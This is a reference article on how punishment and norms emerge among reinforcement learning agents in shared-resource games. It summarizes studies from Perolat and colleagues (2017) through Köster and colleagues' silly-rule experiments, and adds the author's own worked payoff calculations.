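# Learned Sanctioning and Norm-Classifier Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

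## Agents, shared resources and the act of punishing

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to study punishment since 2017. They build worlds like simple video games, in which agents gather food and every agent can hurt others. In the simplest designs, nobody tells the agents when to do this. In others, each agent also learns to predict which behavior the rest of the group will punish. The founding experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and work from 2025 and 2026 still uses versions of their games.

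Sanctioning is an act by which one agent shows approval or disapproval of another, and in these simulations it nearly always means punishment. A norm is a group's shared pattern of punishing some behaviors and leaving others alone. Unlike the everyday meaning, this definition leaves out whether the norm is good. A group that reliably punishes planting blue berries has a norm against planting them, even if they would have fed everyone.

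### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward, which the designer has tied to certain events such as eating an apple. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and in this field it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, for example, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. An agent can therefore learn to wait for its own apples, but apples eaten by other agents add nothing to its reward.

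With many agents learning at once, the usual formal setting is the partially observed Markov game, which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, set out in full. The world is in some state *s*. Each agent *i* sees only part of it, all agents act together, and the next state depends on the current one, on everybody's actions and on chance. Then each agent gets its own reward. In one line:

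oᵢ = O(s, i),  aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | oᵢ),  s′ ~ T(s, a₁, …, aₙ),  rᵢ = Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

O gives agent *i*'s observation, πᵢ is the agent's policy, T gives the probability of each next state s′, Rᵢ is the agent's reward function, and "~" means "drawn at random from".

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of multi-agent games that tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners. An agent in these games normally sees only nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, so most wrongdoing happens out of its sight. Each agent also learns as if the others were part of a fixed environment, but the others are learning too, and Perolat and colleagues note that this breaks the assumption behind single-agent algorithms. A punishment that changed a neighbor's behavior early in training may have no effect later.

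### A social dilemma in numbers

Economists study the conflict between private and shared interest with the public goods game. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) ran a version with human volunteers in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*. Four people get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each token put in returns 0.4 of a token to every member, including the giver.

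I calculated the following figures from those rules for this reference; they are not results from the experiment. If all four players give everything, the pot of 80 tokens becomes 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 96, so the three givers end with 24 each and the fourth with 44. Whatever the other three do, a player who keeps all 20 tokens ends with 12 more than if they had given them all. Keeping the tokens while still taking a share of the pot is called free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without doing the work that produces it.

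If players can punish, and each token spent on punishment takes three from its target, then five tokens take 15 from the free rider, who drops from 44 to 29 and would have done better to contribute and collect 32. But if one giver spends all five tokens, that giver finishes with 19, which is less than if nobody had ever contributed. The other two givers keep their 24 and benefit just as much if the free rider reforms, which makes them second-order free riders. Punishing them would also cost tokens, and as Ozono and colleagues point out, the same problem then recurs at every further level of punishment.

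Punishment that raises contributions does not always leave the group better off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) compared games with and without punishment across 360 experimental conditions and 7,100 people. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but the groups' earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. In the second wave, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect in that wave varied widely, with punishment cutting earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in some settings and raising them from 0.63 to 0.81 in others. Whether players could talk to each other was the best single predictor of whether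 punishment raised or lowered earnings.

In the token game, a contribution returns the same amount however many others contribute, but in much joint work the return depends on what others do. In one *Melting Pot* game, an agent can mine iron ore alone for a reward of 1. Gold ore gives 8 to each miner, but only if exactly two agents mine it within three steps of one another, so an agent that tries for gold while everyone else mines iron gets nothing. This is the start-up problem, the difficulty of beginning joint work when each agent doubts that enough others will join or that they will do so in the same way.

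*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes both motives in the formal definition of a social dilemma that it uses for its own suite of games. In this definition, C(k) is the average payoff of cooperators when k out of n agents cooperate, and D(k) is the average payoff of defectors. Agents must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, so C(n) > D(0), and a higher payoff than cooperators get when defectors exploit them. Defectors must also get more than cooperators, D(k) > C(k), when few agents cooperate, when many do, or in both cases. The definition calls the first case fear and the second greed, and the token game has both.

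These games add space and time to the economists' version. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced them and argued that cooperation is a property of whole policies, not single moves. For example, an agent cooperates by walking to the river and cleaning it for a while, and another agent has to recognize this as cooperation from a few frames of movement.

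### The games

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) sorts such games into commons dilemmas, where agents use up a shared resource, and public goods dilemmas, where an agent must give something up to provide one.

The standard commons game is Commons Harvest. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple, and the apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.025 per step with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none. The average waits for the three nonzero probabilities are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps (calculated here). An agent on its own has no reason to eat the last apple of a patch until the game is nearly over, but an agent in a group does, because another agent may eat it first.

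Clean Up is the usual public goods game. Seven agents eat apples from an orchard while pollution builds up in a nearby river. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and past a certain point they stop growing. Agents have to leave the orchard to clean the river, and they earn no reward for cleaning. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) added a second kind of pollution and made apple growth depend on the imbalance between the two. No apples grow if agents clean both kinds equally, so the group has to settle on one kind to clean.

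The planting game, Allelopathic Harvest, first appeared in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). The *Melting Pot* version has sixteen agents and 348 berry plants in three colors. A berry ripens faster the more plants share its color, so everyone gains if the whole field turns one color. The published rates imply that a field of unripe berries ripens at roughly 0.6 berries per step if it is all one color, against 0.2 for an even mix. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating.

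The planting game thus combines two problems that older research treated separately. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, from essential norms, such as not littering. Conventions hold without enforcement because everybody wants to conform once everybody else does, whereas essential norms require people to act against their own interest. Choosing a color is mostly a problem of convention, while getting agents to plant at all is a problem of essential norms.

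### What a zap does

In most of these games, agents punish by firing a short-range beam, which is called zapping. The details vary a good deal. In one early variant, from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the beam imposes a fine.

| Game and source | Effect on the target | Cost to the agent that fires |
|---|---|---|
| Commons, Perolat and colleagues | Out of play for 25 steps | Time spent chasing and aiming |
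| Commons and clean-up, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* | Loses 50 reward | Loses 1 reward |
| Planting, *Model-free conventions* | Out of play for 200 steps | Cannot fire again for 200 steps |
| Clean-up, Agapiou and colleagues | Out of play for 50 steps | Time |
| Planting, Agapiou and colleagues | First zap: frozen for 25 steps and visibly marked. Second zap within 50 steps: out of play for 25 steps and loses 10 reward | Cannot fire again for 4 steps |

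A zap can change behavior only through the target's own learning. A zapped agent spends 25 steps out of play and collects nothing in that time, so training makes whatever it was doing just before the zap less frequent. This works only if zaps follow one behavior more often than others. Agents zapped at random learn nothing about berries. Misdirected punishment, which targets agents that broke no norm, similarly weakens the link between behavior and punishment.

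Agents can also use the beam selfishly, to remove a competitor from the apples. The number of zaps is therefore not the number of sanctions, and the motive behind any one zap is hard to establish. Vinitsky and colleagues define a sanctioning opportunity as any time one agent is in range of another, and they count firing as disapproval and holding fire as approval. This makes the data easy to collect, but it also counts zaps fired in competition over a berry as moral disapproval.

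Because agents lose reward through punishment even when it works, the most informative measure of a group is its collective return, the sum of all agents' environment rewards in an episode, including the penalties from punishment. This excludes pseudorewards, which are added within an agent's own learning rather than given by the environment. Some designs use pseudorewards to make agents punish, and counting them would raise a group's measured return simply because its agents punished.

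### Norms as public classifications

Agents that each have their own idea of bad behavior need a way to decide what to punish. Several of the later designs draw on an answer from Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes social norms as a community's evaluations of behavior, which mark some acts as deserving approval and others disapproval. Hadfield and Weingast compare this classification to a spam filter, which sorts every incoming message into one of two bins. A normative social order exists when people's conduct follows the classification and the arrangement is an equilibrium, so that nobody gains by departing from it alone.

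No police force is necessary. In the model that Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, develop, enforcement is decentralized: penalties come from ordinary individuals, each deciding separately. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can save a cost *c* by cheating one of them. The only penalty is to stop buying for one period. For a price *P* and a discount factor δ, the model assumes

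δP / (1 + δ) < c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ),

which means that one boycotting buyer is not enough to deter the seller but two are. To take numbers chosen for this reference, let the price be 10, the cost 5 and δ 0.9. Over two periods an honest seller earns 19. A seller who cheats one buyer and loses only that buyer's next purchase earns 19.5, so cheating pays. If both buyers walk away the seller earns 15, and it does not.

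Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, and a boycott by only one of them is wasted. So they need a public classification that both consult, and each must know that the other consults it. It has to match each buyer's private view only closely enough that the buyer prefers living under it to having no deterrence.

Punishing is a burden on the punisher, and Hadfield and Weingast do not assume that people enjoy it. In their model, a buyer joins a boycott over a wrong done to the other buyer because staying out would signal that the arrangement no longer suits them, and deterrence would then collapse for both. This avoids second-order free riding, in which people leave the punishing to others, but only if every punisher is indispensable. The argument is much weaker in a group of sixteen, where fifteen could punish just as effectively.

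Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the idea to AI. A person hired to move boxes will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because the community penalizes breakage. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. They conjecture that AI systems will have to draw on such outside norms, because no designer can write everything into a reward function.

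### Rule, enforcement and compliance

An agent in one of these groups may have to learn up to three things: the rule, how to enforce it, and how to comply with it. Vinitsky and colleagues treat learning the rule separately from the other two. The rule is a classification, for instance that planting blue is wrong. Enforcement means punishing those who break the rule, which requires getting within range, aiming, and judging whether the detour is worth the lost berries. Compliance means not breaking the rule oneself. An agent can comply without representing the rule, if it avoids planting blue only because doing so has tended to end badly. It can also predict accurately what the group punishes without ever punishing anyone.

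Designs differ in how much the experimenter supplies and how much agents learn. In the Classifier Norm Model, introduced by Vinitsky and colleagues in 2021, agents learn enforcement, compliance and a norm classifier, which sorts behavior into approved and disapproved. Köster and colleagues (2022) gave their agents a ready-made classifier and left them to learn enforcement and compliance. The 2017 commons experiments supplied no rule, only apples, a beam and each agent's own reward.

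## Punishment as one more action in commons games

In Perolat and colleagues' main experiment, a group of agents learned to collect apples on a large open map. They could move, turn, stand still, or fire a beam ten squares long and five wide. A hit put the target out of play for 25 steps but changed nobody's score. The learning algorithm treated the beam like any other action, so an agent would keep firing it only if doing so tended to get that agent more apples.

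Apples grew back faster than in the later standard version of the game. An empty spot regrew its apple with a probability of 0.1 per step if five or more apples remained within two squares, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.01 with one or two. The average waits are 10, 20 and 100 steps (calculated here). If no apples remained within two squares, the spot did not regrow its apple until the next episode. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest nearly as well as possible without running out of apples.

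The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one. All actions were random at the start of training, and about one in ten were random later.

One agent's score is a poor guide to how a whole group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four group measures, which the field still uses. For N agents, an episode of T steps and a total reward Rᵢ for each agent *i*, they are:

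- efficiency, U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T
- equality, E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
- sustainability, S = the average time step at which agents collect their rewards
- peace, P = N − (total steps that agents spend out of play) / T

The example values here were calculated for this report. Equality is 1 when everyone collects the same amount and about 0.08 when one agent out of twelve collects everything. Sustainability is about 500 if agents eat at a steady rate throughout a 1,000-step episode, and 250 if they eat at a steady rate for only the first half and then run out of food. A peace score of 9 in a group of twelve means three agents are out of play at any given time.

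### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Training had three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, agents wandered and ate any apples they came across. They found no benefit in firing and soon stopped, so peace rose. Apples stayed plentiful because the agents were bad at collecting them.

In the second phase, the tragedy, the agents had learned to harvest well. Every agent harvested as fast as it could, and by about halfway through an episode no apples were left. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when its members acted at random.

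The third phase began around episode 1,500, when agents learned to zap rivals when apples were scarce and eat what the rivals would have eaten. They gradually began doing this when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to having fewer agents eating at once, since those not in time-out could harvest freely without exhausting the patches. When they disabled the beam and trained the agents again, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

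That comparison shows that the beam helped, but it doesn't quite establish why. Some agents might also have learned from being zapped to leave the last apples alone. Taking the beam away from fully trained agents could test this, because the apples should still last if the agents had learned restraint.

Later groups of agents have not always recovered. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten agents in a similar game with a time-out beam, rewarding them only for apples. The average return peaked near 67 and then fell to roughly 50 as the agents learned to strip the patches, and sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, gave half of their ten agents more reward per apple than the other half. Peace fell as well in their experiment, so the agents were fighting but still depleting the apples. Tang, Kong and colleagues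 (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that independent learners with a punishment action often fail to cooperate. Adding a beam can therefore lead to the recovery seen in 2017, but whether it does probably depends on the details of the game.

### Territory

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve to see whether agents would use it to claim land. That agent learned to keep the others out of part of the map. It roamed over a smaller area than the others and collected more apples. The apples lasted inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents generally exhausted the rest of the map. The standard economic argument for private property is that an owner who expects to harvest a resource later has a reason not to exhaust it now.

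Next, all twelve agents got the beam, on maps where walls divided the apples into regions. Rewards were more unequal when regions were easier to defend. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard one took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up on one such map, but they never did on another where one region was richer than the rest. With more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

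*Melting Pot* later built this into its tests. In the walled commons game in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the recommended solution is to capture a room and zap anyone who comes out of the corridor. In the open version, Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping visitors who get too close to a patch. Some of those visitors had trained alongside agents that received a pseudoreward for zapping. They learned to dodge the beam skillfully but still overharvested.

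Guarding a territory benefits the guard, but a group can have too many guards. Perolat and colleagues compared the average returns of agents that used the beam and agents that did not, for every possible mix of the two. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. Yet the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. In the economists' token game, people punish too little because the punisher pays and everybody benefits. Here the agent that fires the beam gets most of the benefit, and agents use it more than is good for the group.

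### Envy and guilt

A fine takes away most of this private benefit, since a fined rival stays in the game and keeps eating. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a beam that reduced the target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1. Agents trained to maximize only their own reward did badly with it in a commons game and a clean-up game. Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward that the agents were trained to maximize.

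They borrowed a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in which people dislike having less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike having more. Because agents in these games eat at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time. At each step, agent *i* learns from the subjective reward uᵢ:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

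eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rᵢ is the reward from the environment, and eⱼ is agent *j*'s running total of rewards, which is multiplied by γλ at each step. The first sum covers the agents ahead of agent *i*, and α sets the penalty for being behind them. The second sum covers the agents behind agent *i*, and β sets the penalty for being ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

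Suppose five agents have running totals of 12, 4, 3, 3 and 3. (The numbers are invented for this reference, and they ignore one step's fading.) The agent with 4 feels envy but no guilt. Only one agent is ahead of it, by 8, so its envy costs it 5/4 × 8 = 10 on this step. It has three options:

- If it does nothing, its subjective reward is −10.
- If it eats an apple, it gains 1 and the gap narrows to 7, which gives 1 − 8.75 = −7.75.
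- If it fines the leader, it pays 1 and drops to 3, while the leader drops to −38. Nobody is ahead of it any more, so its subjective reward is −1.

Fining is by far the best choice, even though it lowers the agent's actual score. This is how envy produces punishers.

If the leader has guilt but no envy, its leads of 8, 9, 9 and 9 over the others reduce its reward by 0.05/4 × 35, or about 0.44. Fining the agent with 4 would widen the gap and take a point from the leader, for a subjective reward of about −2, so guilt gives it no reason to punish. Eating another apple still raises its immediate reward, because the apple brings 1 and adds only 0.05 to the guilt. But the extra guilt returns at every later step until the running total fades. If γλ is above 0.95 and the agent stays in the lead, the extra guilt adds up to more than the apple's reward (ignoring the discounting of later rewards), so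 the agent does better to hold back or do something that feeds the others.

In the commons game, a single envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining those who overharvested, while five guilty agents improved the harvest only a little. In the clean-up game, envy did not help, but in groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean the river regularly. Hughes and colleagues point out that the commons requires agents only to refrain from overharvesting, which a well-timed fine discourages directly. A fine for not cleaning doesn't make cleaning any more attractive. When they delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared.

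The envious agents saved the apples but lost huge amounts of reward to fines. The guilty agents avoided that loss, but selfish agents could exploit them, so guilt worked only if most of the group had it.

Envy also leads agents to punish others who have done nothing wrong. In a two-player game, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer one could press a button to remove the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so. Demir and colleagues found something similar in a harvest game where half the agents got a reward of 1.5 per apple and half got 0.5. They trained agents with a related fairness reward, which penalizes an agent when its rewards differ from the average of the others. The two halves zapped equally often, but the agents with the higher reward per apple spent more time out of play, which suggests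 that the other half were targeting them. Rescaling each agent's reward to its own observed range removed this difference.

The formula also requires every agent to know every other agent's running total, which Hughes and colleagues supplied at each step. In many settings, agents can't see these totals. In the harvest game of *OpenSocialJax* (2026), for instance, each agent's instructions state that it will never see the others' scores. Demir and colleagues let agents exchange estimates when they are in view of one another. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. Agents learned to cooperate this way in all three environments tested.

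### When costly punishment spreads

Hughes and colleagues built the motive to punish into the agents. In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) asked how large such a motive has to be. Their model uses evolutionary game theory, not reinforcement learning, so strategies that earn more than average become more common.

There are two very large populations. Members of the first play the public goods game in groups of G, where each may contribute an amount c and the multiplier is r. Members of the second watch one player each and decide in advance whether to punish. A punisher whose player fails to contribute pays a cost k, and the player pays a fine f. Write x for the share of players who contribute and p for the share of watchers who punish. Then the two shares change at the rates

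dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rc/G − c + fp)

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[δ_C x + (δ_D − k)(1 − x)]

By the first equation, contributing spreads only if p is larger than (c − rc/G)/f. With the token game's figures (c = 20, r = 1.6, G = 4 and a fine f of 15), this threshold is 12/15, so more than 80% of the watchers must be punishers (calculated here).

In the second equation, δ_C is the extra payoff for being a punisher when the player contributes, and δ_D is the extra payoff when the player does not, before the cost k. If both are zero, punishers become rarer for as long as anyone fails to contribute. This is the usual puzzle of costly punishment. Other values lead to very different results:

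| Extra payoff for punishers | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| δ_C > 0 and δ_D > k | Everyone contributes and every watcher punishes |
| δ_C = 0 and δ_D > k | Everyone contributes, but some watchers may not punish |
| δ_C > 0 and δ_D < k | Either everyone contributes and punishes or nobody does, depending on the starting shares |
| δ_C < 0 and δ_D > k | Contributing and punishing rise and fall in endless cycles |
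| δ_C < 0 and δ_D < k | Both die out |

The cycles arise because once punishment has led most players to contribute, punishers are at a disadvantage. Their numbers then fall, free riding returns, and punishing becomes advantageous again.

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback from the environment can produce punishment by itself. This is true within the model, but the model assumes δ_C and δ_D without explaining where they come from. They might stand for social approval, or for the reward for correct punishment that some later agent designs include. The model also lets watchers punish only players who failed to contribute, so misdirected punishment cannot happen, and Wang and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Misdirected punishment is the central problem in the commons game of 2017, because a player benefits from removing a rival whether or not the rival has done anything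 wrong.

### Competitive and norm-enforcing zaps

When an agent zaps a neighbor beside a patch with two apples left, it may be protecting the patch from overharvesting or trying to take both apples, and the zap looks the same in either case. Researchers classify such acts differently. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) counts stunning as part of defection. In its two-agent harvest game, each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both showed restraint and left each other alone, compared with 0.06 when both stunned each other and stripped the patches. Demir and colleagues count a zap as defection only if its target was not defecting. Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping to protect the apples.

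A zap is competitive if the agent fires because removing the target leaves more for itself, and norm-enforcing if it fires because of what the target did. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know what the target had just done, and must compare how agents treat violators with how they treat equally close neighbors who had done nothing wrong.

Wu and Silva take a step towards this with a measure called punishment accuracy, the share of zaps that hit an agent with a bad reputation. Agents lose reputation by, for example, eating one of the last two apples in view or zapping an agent in good standing. The agents trained on apples alone had the lowest accuracy of any group tested, which fits the view that their zaps were mostly competitive. But the measure depends on how many agents have bad reputations. If seven in ten do, an agent firing at random will score about 70%. A better measure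 would subtract the score expected from firing at random at whoever is in range.

Even then, rule-breakers may be the agents nearest the apples, and so the most tempting to remove. Research on human punishment has the same difficulty. Raihani and Bshary (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Punishment* and argued that people often punish to match or outdo others rather than to deter cheating. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six small games designed to separate such motives. In each game, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing, and the participant could pay 10 pence to reduce that player's money. A competitive punisher should punish thieves and non-thieves alike, except in the one game where punishing costs both sides the same and so gives no advantage. A norm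 enforcer should punish every thief, unless a computer made the decision to steal.

More than 40% of participants never punished. About 13% punished in a pattern that fitted a dislike of unequal payoffs, about 1% fitted norm enforcement exactly, and hardly anyone fitted pure competition. The games were one-off and punishing could not change anyone's later behavior, so the results may understate how often people punish to deter. The method would work well for trained agents, because an experimenter can put the same agent in the same situation thousands of times. The table gives a version designed for this reference, using a commons game in which the rule is to leave the last apple of a patch.

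| Staged situation | Competitive agent | Envious agent | Norm-enforcing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor approaches a half-full patch that both can reach | Fires | Fires if the neighbor is ahead | Holds fire |
| A neighbor eats the last apple of a patch, with no others in reach | Holds fire | Fires if the neighbor is ahead | Fires |
| A richer neighbor that broke no rule stands far from any apples | Holds fire | Fires | Holds fire |

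Real agents would not follow these patterns perfectly. A network that has learned to fire near apples may also fire where there is nothing to gain, so the useful measure is the difference in firing rates between situations.

Territory is a harder case. If every agent zaps intruders, the group arguably has a norm against trespassing. A further test would be whether an agent also zaps intruders in another agent's patch. An agent rewarded only for the apples it collects has little reason to do that.

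## Enforcing a rule that the experimenter wrote

In the commons games, an agent gets more food by removing a neighbor, so it's hard to infer its motive from its zaps. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game that avoids this problem. Berries are so plentiful that agents don't compete for them, and zapping earns a reward only if the target has broken a rule. The experimenters wrote the rule into the game, but the agents had to learn to enforce and follow it, starting from raw pixels and random movements.

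### The berry game

A population has twelve agents, each with its own neural network. Eight, drawn at random, play in each 1,000-step episode. Their world is 33 squares wide and 12 high, and each agent sees a 15-by-15-square window centered on itself. From the middle of the map, that window covers 45% of the world (calculated here), so agents can see much of what the others do.

Berries come in 24 colors. Eating one earns 4 points, but the pink ones are poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats a pink berry, and from then on each berry gives that agent only 1 point. No agent can see whether it or any other agent is poisoned.

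The poison greatly reduces an agent's score. Suppose that all colors are equally common and that an agent eats every berry it meets, one every ten steps. (These assumptions and the figures that follow are this reference's own.) On average, the agent eats its first pink berry at step 240, as its 24th berry. The poison takes effect at step 340, and the agent finishes with about 200 points. An agent that ate at the same pace but avoided pink would finish with 400.

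But the agent has eaten about ten other berries by the time its rewards drop, and nothing connects the drop with the pink one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. The training procedure probably made it worse by cutting each agent's experience into stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and its effect would hardly ever fall within the same stretch.

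Köster and colleagues trained populations under three conditions. Five populations had no rules. Fifteen had what the experimenters call the important rule, a taboo on pink berries. Another fifteen had the important rule and a silly rule, a taboo on a second, harmless color.

An agent that eats a taboo berry changes color in the other agents' view and stays marked until one of them zaps it. The marked agent can't see its own mark. If it could, it would know at once which berry caused the mark, and the credit assignment problem would disappear.

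Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly label acts unlawful and citizens' juries declared people outlaws, but ordinary people did the enforcing. The mark is a public classification like Hadfield and Weingast's, but the agents have no private views that it must match.

### What a zap is worth

An agent that fires a zap loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target is marked, the agent that fired also receives a reward of 35 points.

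| Target | Agent that fires | Target's loss | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 | −20 |

The first hit removes the mark, so only one agent can collect the bounty. An agent that leaves the punishing to others misses the bounty, so agents have no incentive for second-order free riding. Two agents that staged offenses to collect the bounty would lose 20 points between them each time.

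The payoffs also imply several thresholds, all calculated here. An agent that sometimes mistakes an unmarked neighbor for a marked one still gains on average by firing if more than 20/35 of its targets, or 57%, are marked. A chase is worthwhile if it takes less time than eating four berries. A poisoned agent gives up only 1 point for each berry it misses, so its chase can take four times as long and still be worthwhile. A taboo berry earns 4 points and being zapped loses 35, so eating the berry loses points on average once the chance of a zap exceeds about 11%. This threshold is lower when other food is close by.

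A correct zap lowers the group's total score unless it changes what agents do later. Each berry that an agent eats while unpoisoned rather than poisoned is worth 3 extra points, so the group recovers its loss if the zap leads to about seven such berries. A misdirected zap loses the group 55 points and has no such benefit.

### Enforcement first, compliance later

The agents consistently learned to make fewer misdirected zaps first, which raised the collective return. These zaps fell fastest in the populations without rules, where zapping was never rewarded.

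Next, agents zapped marked neighbors much more often, as they learned that zapping neighbors of a certain color earned points. Later these zaps became rarer again, but agents were also eating fewer taboo berries by then, so there were fewer offenders to punish. Without that second measurement, the drop in zaps could have been mistaken for a breakdown in enforcement. The time that agents spend marked is a less useful measure, because it falls when punishers become quicker, even if agents break the rule just as often.

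Populations without rules never learned to avoid the poison. In both groups with rules, agents soon spent less time poisoned than agents in populations without rules. After the initial learning, the populations with rules also had higher collective returns, even counting the reward lost to zapping.

The zap works because it comes sooner than the poison's effect. An agent that loses 35 points shortly after eating a pink berry can learn to avoid pink berries far more easily than one whose berries lose value 100 steps later, and it never has to discover that pink berries are poisonous. Köster and colleagues see a parallel in human food customs such as soaking maize in an alkaline solution, which protects people's health although many who do it don't know why.

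The agents benefited because the experimenters knew which berry was poisonous and made that one taboo. Punishment taught the agents to avoid any berry the game labeled taboo, including the harmless one in populations with the silly rule.

### One object in an empty room

In a group of eight, every agent reacts to the others, so group totals don't show what any one agent has learned. Köster and colleagues therefore saved copies of each agent at 20 points in its training and tested them separately. They put each copy in a small room with only one object in front of it, either a berry or a marked agent. The copy could act but not learn. A trial ended when the copy ate the berry or zapped the marked agent, or after 30 steps. A short trial meant the copy had gone straight for the object. They ran each test 20 times and averaged the results over the population's twelve agents.

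Only agents from the two groups with rules learned to avoid the pink berry. Agents trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless taboo berry. They avoided pink more strongly and zapped the marked agent sooner than agents trained with the important rule alone. None of the agents had been in this room during training, so they had learned responses to the objects themselves and not only habits tied to a busy map.

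Agents in the tests were quick to zap a marked agent, but the tests included no unmarked agent, so they don't show whether agents would have spared one in the same position. The full game provides some evidence that they would have, because misdirected zaps became rare there.

### A rule against a harmless berry

Agents with the silly rule, and so two taboo colors, ended up eating fewer taboo berries than agents with one taboo, and they spent less time poisoned. Early in training they ate more taboo berries and punished one another more, but their taboo eating then fell faster. The silly rule still has drawbacks, since it puts a good food off limits and every zap that enforces it takes 20 points from the group.

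For a while, this raised the group's collective return. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the collective returns of the two sets of fifteen populations in each. The populations with the silly rule did better in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), but only the differences in the fourth and fifth remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Those two differences are large, about 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations between populations by this report's calculation. Training lasted about a billion steps, so the gain is well supported from roughly 300 million to 500 million steps. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), reports the same test results but numbers the periods differently.

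The advantage in avoiding poison lasted longer than the advantage in points. In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues suggest two reasons. Agents keep losing points by maintaining a useless rule, and they may have avoided taboo berries clumsily, for example by moving more slowly in general. Populations with only the important rule also had time to catch up.

### Practice in punishing

Köster and colleagues attribute the gain to a difference between enforcement and compliance. Much of enforcement is the same for every rule, since an agent has to chase the offender, aim and fire, whereas complying requires an agent to recognize each forbidden berry before eating it. A silly rule creates more offenses, which gives agents more practice in punishing. Agents that punish well catch those that eat pink berries more quickly and reliably, which makes the important rule easier to learn.

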